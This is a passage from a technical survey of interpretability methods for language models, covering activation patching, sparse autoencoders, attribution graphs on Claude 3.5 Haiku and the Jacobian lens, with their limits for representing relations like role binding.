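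Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for dormant pathways rejects good directions. In the copying network, they drop the ignored part of unit 3's direction, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. It falls because they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling that vector to length one brings the output back to 5, but rescaling what remains of the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger, since a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

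Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general reason for caution. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. If replacing the whole activation shifts the logit difference by 6 and replacing a learned part shifts it by 9, replacing the rest must shift it by about −3. The learned part's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better.

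The usual training objective for distributed alignment search rewards larger effects, so it favours such parts. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given film reviews and chose between "terrible" and "great". A learned direction at the end of the network shifted the logit difference three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the effect of replacing the input, most of this excess disappeared, and they found the same in fourteen models. In the middle layers, training with the usual objective even produced directions that had an effect at places where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect.

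Researchers should therefore report the effect of replacing the whole activation as well as the effect of replacing any learned part. The MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspect because replacing the whole MLP activation did not shift the output as intended. In the residual stream, replacing the direction also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation (140.7 versus 123.6 per cent), but there the whole activation clearly had an effect of its own.

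### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search assumes that a variable corresponds to one or more directions. Models represent some concepts in other ways, such as by arranging the days of the week around a circle, so it seems natural to allow nonlinear maps too. Researchers can transform an activation with a small invertible network, exchange some entries of the result, and transform it back.

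Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on these maps, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.

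The result holds because an activation that differs for every input identifies the input. A sufficiently complex map can then compute the algorithm's answer after the exchange and construct an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map does the computation that researchers hoped to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John to test the hypothesis that a model represents the order in which the names occur. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a complex nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even at the start, when the weights were random and the model could not do the task. The model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

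This problem resembles that of probes memorising their labels, and testing on new cases helps with both. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside the data used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. The proof also no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may add computation of their own.

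### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even without complex maps, more than one explanation can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", with different intermediate steps. Theirs had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

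Eighty-five circuits computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. The opposite approach starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that match its variables. Both algorithms tested this way achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 different placements between them. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

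One pragmatic reply is that an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it is useful, even if other explanations do so equally well. But that doesn't settle whether a model really has a variable for the lender when an explanation without that variable fits just as well.

Another reply is that these networks are tiny and language models may be different. Language models perform many tasks at once, and when Méloux and colleagues trained their networks on up to four logical functions together, the number of explanations fell. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can count all the circuits in a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. Until it is known, a perfect score for one hypothesis is only weak evidence against rivals that researchers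 haven't tested.

### What each kind of evidence supports

For their example of a model that refuses harmful requests, Joshi and colleagues also set out which claims the evidence on each rung of Pearl's ladder supports:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is present in this layer | This layer computes the refusal |
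| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work against new tricks for avoiding refusals |
| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work for other prompts |

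Most patching results belong in the middle row. According to Joshi and colleagues, these results show that changing certain components is sufficient to shift a model's behaviour on average. Whether the components are necessary is a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on what else is held fixed. In the Hydra effect, for example, a layer can be necessary if its backup stays as it was but unnecessary if the backup can compensate. Joshi and colleagues recommend both restoring and disrupting a behaviour as a practical step towards testing necessity.

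As McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know every parameter of a neural network and can intervene as often as they like, so they can easily test what happens when they rerun a prompt with one activation changed. They can't as easily test a counterfactual about a concept, such as what the model would have answered if it had represented Ben as the lender. A patch meant to change the lender may also change other information, or act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

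In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example when a paper used patching to identify "the circuit" for a behaviour. The researchers judged the wording of the claims, including common verbs such as "encodes" that authors may not have meant causally, so the count doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

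## Sparse feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

Probes and patches test for a concept that researchers have already chosen. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet was found this way. Because the features aren't chosen in advance, the method can find variables that nobody thought to probe for.

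### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength, a sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list f of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from this list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Multiplying x by the matrix W_enc gives one number per feature. The function σ sets negative or low numbers to zero, so most features are inactive on any one token. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small. An activation in this model has 768 entries,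 and the dictionaries have between 768 and 98,304 features.

Training minimises this loss over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could rebuild every activation from hundreds of features that mean nothing individually. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each activation. In Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary, an average of 35 of the 768 features were active on each token.

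To label a feature, researchers read the passages on which it is most active and check which next tokens it makes more likely. A language model can also draft the label. Researchers can then test the label by asking another model to use it to predict which passages activate the feature. Accurate predictions show that the label fits the feature's activity, but not that the model being studied uses the feature.

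### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the model computes one feature from another. For this, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input by way of sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ:

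ŷ(ℓ) = sum of W(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

Here a(ℓ′) lists the strengths of the features at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds their directions for layer ℓ.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. On average, 235 features were active on each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. They also replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The altered model's top next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers used only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

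An attribution graph describes the computation on a single prompt. To draw one, Ameisen and colleagues first add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original run. The altered model's output now matches the original's exactly on this prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is an edge of the graph:

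edge(s→t) = (strength of s) × (effect of one unit of s on the input to t)

If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the input of a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has a value of 2. If the other edges into "Texas" add up to 1, its total input is 3, and it is active if 3 exceeds its threshold.

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

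### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have worked out that the state is Texas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it contains both the shortcut and the two-step route.

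Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

They then tested the intermediate step directly. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found "California" features where "Texas" features had been. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in other places also worked, although the features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

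This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. It would be stronger if the "California" features had come from a prompt with a different answer, such as one about California's largest city. The answer to the Oakland prompt is Sacramento, so features that also encoded that answer would have produced the same result. However, Lindsey and colleagues injected only the features they had labelled "California", not those that promote "Sacramento".

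In these experiments, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. Changes in other features are weaker evidence because the researchers hold part of the network at fixed values, so some features are bound to change as the graph predicts. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. One layer after a change, the graph's model and the real one shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers.

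A cross-layer transcoder can also make a computation look shorter than it is. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps in a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer, and 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph did not. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" may therefore stand for several steps in the model.

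The group labels also simplify what the features represent. One of the "Texas" features is active on text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe software that other groups have since written to draw such graphs for open models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

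### Which colour belongs to which shape

The Dallas prompt mentions only one city and asks for one capital, so there is only one way to pair them. The texts "red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" pair the same colors and shapes differently. If a dictionary has features for red, blue, square and circle, both texts activate the same four. As with Ana, Ben and the car, researchers can't distinguish the two texts using only a list of active features. If the list were all they had, the method would be useless for relational concepts.

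One remedy is a composite feature, such as one for red squares. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. The two texts activate different features in the larger dictionary.

But the model has to compute the composite before the colours and shapes mix. Suppose red and square each add 1 to the input of a "red square" feature with a threshold of 1.5. The feature is then correctly active only if both are present. If its input is instead the sum of all four colour and shape features, it is active for both texts, and so is a "blue square" feature built the same way.

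Token positions can keep the objects apart. The table shows the active features in an ideal case in which each shape's position holds only that shape and its colour:

| Where | "red square, blue circle" | "blue square, red circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | red, blue, square, circle | red, blue, square, circle |
| At "square" | red, square | blue, square |
| At "circle" | blue, circle | red, circle |

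At "square", the model has processed only the first colour. By "circle", it has processed both, so attention must carry over information from the nearer one and not the other. Researchers who record features separately at each position can then tell which colour goes with which shape, even without composite features.

Composite features also become impractical when there are many fillers. With 1,000 names there are 999,000 ordered pairs of lender and borrower, but only 2,000 combinations of one name with one role, such as "Ana as lender". A model that used a separate feature for every pair would also have to learn each pair from examples, and might fail on a new one.

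A transcoder feature compares a sum of inputs with a threshold, so it can't represent some relations without intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this when they studied addition. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second pair of problems contains the same four numbers and so has the same total input. A single step therefore can't produce a general feature for "the sum is 5". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found intermediate features for particular pairs, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The same limit applies to a feature for "both shapes have the same colour". If it is active on two reds and on two blues, it must also be active on red and blue in at least one order.

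### What graphs leave out about attention

Suppose the text continues "The colour of the square is". To answer, the model has to fetch the colour from the position of "square", not "circle". An attention head does this if its query at the end of the text matches the key at "square" better than the key at "circle". The link between colour and shape then affects the answer through where the head attends.

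Attribution graphs don't explain why the head took its information from "square", because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed. A graph for this prompt could still show that a "red" feature at "square" promotes the answer "red". In their example, the prompt asks for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

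The researchers also hold attention fixed when they test the graphs. If they replaced "square" with "circle" in the features for the question, the head would keep attending to the square, even if it would have switched to the circle in a normal run. The experiment could therefore miss the mechanism that links the colour to the shape.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest studying the choice of position separately. Apart from adjustments for position and scale, the match between a query and a key is a sum over pairs of features:

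match = sum of fₛ gₜ (dₛᵀ M dₜ)

Here fₛ is the strength of feature s at the position where the head forms its query, and gₜ is the strength of feature t at a position the head might attend to. The directions of these features are dₛ and dₜ, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. For the coloured shapes, a large term that pairs "the question is about a square" with "this is a square" would explain why the head attends to the square. Researchers would then need to change one of these features, let the attention weights adjust, and check whether the model names the other colour.

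### When an adjective changes the noun

Reading features position by position is easiest if a "square" feature stays active when the text says "red square". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns or noun phrases, adding up to five adjectives one at a time. They placed each phrase in the sentence "This is a …" and compared the features active at the noun. One would expect "yellow shovel" to keep the features of "shovel" and add some for yellow.

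When adjectives were added to a noun, between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's original features typically switched off. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The general pattern held for several kinds of sparse autoencoder and for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In artificial data that Bolik and colleagues built by adding known features, large enough dictionaries behaved as expected, so sparse autoencoders don't inevitably cause this loss.

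Some of the loss may be harmless. A feature might be active on "shovel" because the word comes directly after "a", and it should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active earlier in the network, so the model may already have used their information. At the noun, about 80 per cent of these previously active features had inputs close to zero, which suggests that their contribution had faded rather than been strongly suppressed.

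Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations for the losses. Interference between overlapping directions seemed too weak to explain their size and pattern. A specific feature might also have replaced a general one, but autoencoders designed to prevent this lost features at similar rates. Whatever the cause, overlap between sets of active features is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Grouping words by this overlap matched human categories such as birds no better than grouping them by raw activations. The overlap also barely correlated with people's judgements of how typical an example is of its category, such as judging a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin.

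### Dictionaries of different sizes

Another problem is that a dictionary may contain a composite feature even if the model represents its parts separately. Suppose red and square have perpendicular directions of length one, and an activation contains each with strength 3. Two separate features have a total strength of 6, while a single "red square" feature in the combined direction needs a strength of only √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the composite has the smaller penalty, so training favours it if the dictionary has room.

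Leask and colleagues tested how features depend on dictionary size by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one, including one for the phrase "make sure", were unlike anything in the smaller one. Adding these tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Adding features that closely resembled existing ones tended to make reconstructions worse, because the same information was then counted twice.

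Some of the similar features were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller dictionary, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In an earlier study, for example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. One was active on letters, another on digits, and the third on encoded ordinary text. Other features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, as a composite of them would.

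Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary to look for composite features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and several others. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts explained 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so many features contain something that this breakdown misses.

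For relational concepts, a "red square" feature doesn't show that the model itself treats red squares as a unit, because the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty may have produced the feature. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. Researchers also need to test the composite against its parts by changing red and square separately in the model.

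### General features with gaps

The sparsity penalty can also cause a general feature to stay inactive on some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a feature for women's names. If another feature detects only "Lily", the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by switching off the general feature for that name. The general feature then stands for "women's names except Lily". Similarly, a feature for one thing causing another might be inactive on "the frost killed the crop" because a feature for frost damage had replaced it. Researchers who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the cause.

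Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measured this with six types of autoencoder trained on representations of images. They linked two features when the specific one, such as "tennis racket", was usually accompanied by the general one, such as "tennis". Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. In the standard type, 80 of 2,120 linked features were at depth three or more. A type trained to reconstruct each activation first from a few features and then from more produced deeper hierarchies, with 1,147 of 3,341 linked features at depth three or more.

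Even when both features were active, a stronger specific feature tended to weaken the general one, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Forcing features into a fixed hierarchy didn't solve the problem. It made general and specific features active together, but the supposedly specific ones were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. These results come from images, so the numbers may differ for text.

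Cao and colleagues built a tree into a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. They assign most features to a parent, and a feature can be active only if its parent is. Each level of the tree must also improve on a reconstruction that the levels above it have already attempted. If x̂₁ is the contribution of the first level, x̂₂ that of the second, and so on, the reconstruction loss for three levels is:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂)‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂ + x̂₃)‖²

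This pushes a parent to represent something that its children share. But unrelated features can also be active together. For example, a feature for words like "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Cao and colleagues therefore counted a pair as valid only if both directions were also among the five closest to a probe for the child's concept.

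The tree produced many more valid pairs than the other designs. It had less splitting and absorption than a standard dictionary, and about as little as the best earlier design, and it reconstructed activations more accurately than either. However, it also had more features that were never active, and some of its pairs were still unrelated. The tree makes general features more reliable, which would help a search for a general concept of cause. It doesn't by itself link a colour to a shape or a person to a role, because it only records which concepts are special cases of others.

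### New combinations

A structured representation should also work for pairings that never occurred in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features were known. In the simplest case, the training data paired feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, and the test data paired feature 1 with 3. A classifier had to determine from the recovered features whether the strength of feature 1 was above 0.5. During training it could succeed by tracking feature 2, which always accompanied feature 1, but this shortcut failed on the new pairing.

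Sparse autoencoders did poorly on such tests, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues investigated whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. An encoder computes the feature strengths in one step, using weights it learned from the training data. They replaced it with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of features separately for each activation. With the true dictionary, FISTA led to about 97 per cent accuracy on new combinations, for between 50 and 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, it hardly improved on the original encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong and no choice of feature strengths could compensate.

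The researchers also learned dictionaries by alternating between FISTA and small corrections to the directions. This worked well with up to 500 features, reaching 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. In a test with 100 features, about 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the match between recovered and true features from 0.5 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Sparse autoencoders did not reach this level even with more data. With 10,000 features, the match for the alternating method fell to about 0.3. Dictionaries for language models are usually larger than that, so the method does not yet solve the problem at a realistic size.

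Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks, using real activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with the alternating method, 94.6 with a sparse autoencoder and 95.6 with a probe on the raw activations. These tasks did not withhold any combinations of concepts, and no public benchmark for natural language does. The failure on new combinations is clear in artificial data, but nobody has measured how badly it affects dictionaries for language models.

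## Methods that translate activations into words

Researchers have to label the features of a sparse autoencoder themselves, but other methods translate an activation directly into words. The simplest methods list single words from the model's vocabulary, and more elaborate ones write whole sentences.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding, normally the model's last step, to an activation h from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers would add nothing:

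logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model does before its last step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies this method to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top words are generic continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

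The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a concept along the direction the unembedding reads. This is roughly true of late layers but often false of early ones. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the method is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. But a map can do this well by predicting the answer early, without showing the intermediate steps. On one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about a third of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first.

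### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) corrects the logit lens by measuring how changing an activation affects the model's later output. The paper mostly studies Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let h be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final be the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. If researchers change h by a small amount δ, the final vector changes by approximately:

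(∂h_final / ∂h) δ

The derivative in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes with entry j of the earlier one. The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects what the model happens to do with a concept in that prompt. To find out what the concept does in general, Gurnee and colleagues take the average over a thousand pieces of text, each 128 tokens long, and over all pairs of positions in them:

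J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. The lens then applies the unembedding as before:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix J leaves the activation unchanged. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and an early layer stored "spider" in the second while the unembedding read it from the first. The logit lens would miss the word. If later layers usually copy the second entry into the first, J has a large number in row 1, column 2, so the Jacobian lens finds it.

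In the Gemma example, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was sometimes modest. The Jacobian lens's lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, and in the last few layers they only give the next token.

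Averaging also determines which concepts the lens can find. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any single prompt. For a direction v of length one, they split the size of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J v‖ = a × ρ₁ × ρ₂

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors, ρ₁ and ρ₂, lie between 0 and 1. The first is high if the effect stays the same across later token positions, and the second is high if it stays the same across contexts. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, ρ₂ is 0 and the lens can't detect the direction, however strong its effect on each prompt. The lens therefore suits concepts with a steady effect, such as the topic of a document. A representation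 of who lent the car may affect the output differently depending on the question, so the lens might detect it only weakly even if the model uses it.

### Exchanging one concept for another

The lens also gives every word its own direction in activation space, which researchers can use to change an activation. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they first find the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to the activation. Call these amounts s and a. They then swap them:

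h′ = h + (a − s) v_spider + (s − a) v_ant

If s is 5 and a is 1, the edit subtracts four units of the spider direction and adds four units of the ant direction. Everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 outputs "8". When Gurnee and colleagues made this exchange at every token position, it output "6". They repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, which require an unstated intermediate fact, and picked each replacement at random from the same category. The output changed as predicted on 54 per cent of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and on 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

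In these experiments, the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "eight", exchanging the concept could change the answer without changing any intermediate step. The Dallas experiment with attribution graphs left a similar doubt. To test for overlap, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers themselves, and varied the layers at which they made each exchange. If overlap were responsible, both exchanges should start to work at the same depth, but exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

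A rhyme gives similar evidence. Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". The lens already listed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the model's activations, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", which is hard to explain if it only made the model more likely to output "light".

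A general representation of France should work for any question about France. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made the same exchange, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They tested four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions for each kind and twelve exchanges per question. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit.

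Success rates varied widely around the average. At normal strength, 42 of 48 exchanges of countries worked, but none of the 48 exchanges of numbers did. Exchanges mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may represent small numbers along directions different from those for the number words, or compute with them in another way. For countries, the experiment shows that the model uses the same representation for several questions.

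### How much of an activation matters

At any one position in the middle layers, only about 25 of the lens's directions are clearly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built by combining a few of the lens's directions with positive weights. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

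To find out how important the J-space part of an activation is, the researchers needed representations of concepts that didn't come from the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting vector into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

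The researchers next asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the parts outside the J-space. Some advantage is expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. Since the researchers also scaled the edits to the same size, the result shows that the J-space part has more effect for its size, but not how much of the effect it would account for at its natural size.

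Reasoning is a better test, since the answer is a different word from the concept exchanged. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, and split each average into a J-space part and a remainder, as before. Exchanging the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the remainders did so in 28 per cent, although they held 85 to 90 per cent of the variance. That figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the concept's J-space values at their original levels. Later layers had apparently been using the remainder to restore the concept in the J-space.

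### Tasks that don't use the listed words

The model can use information without using the lens's representation of it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for the question that followed:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
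| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but the model used this representation only to name the language or recall a fact about it. A word in the lens's list is evidence only that the information is readable, even though the lens is built from average effects on the output.

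The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When asked to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have had some representation of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

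Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer immediately.

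### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has a direction for each token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. In a transcript about blackmail, for example, it lists "black". Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such gaps explain some of their failed exchanges.

As a partial remedy, the researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. They then corrected the average for what all the words have in common and used the result as the word's direction. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing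 Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also extends the Jacobian lens to longer names.

Longer names don't solve the binding problem. Gurnee and colleagues note that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these concepts are connected. As with the features for coloured shapes, the list for "Ana lent Ben the car" could be the same as the list for "Ben lent Ana the car". The exchanges don't show how concepts are connected either, since they replace one concept with another and leave the roles unchanged. The model may well represent roles in the J-space or elsewhere, but the lens can't display them.

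### Attempts to reproduce the results

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) also reports a replication he and two colleagues ran on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over only 25 texts, but this should matter little because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were almost enough.

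Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The lens worked on prompts in several languages and on prompts with typos, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer itself worked better.

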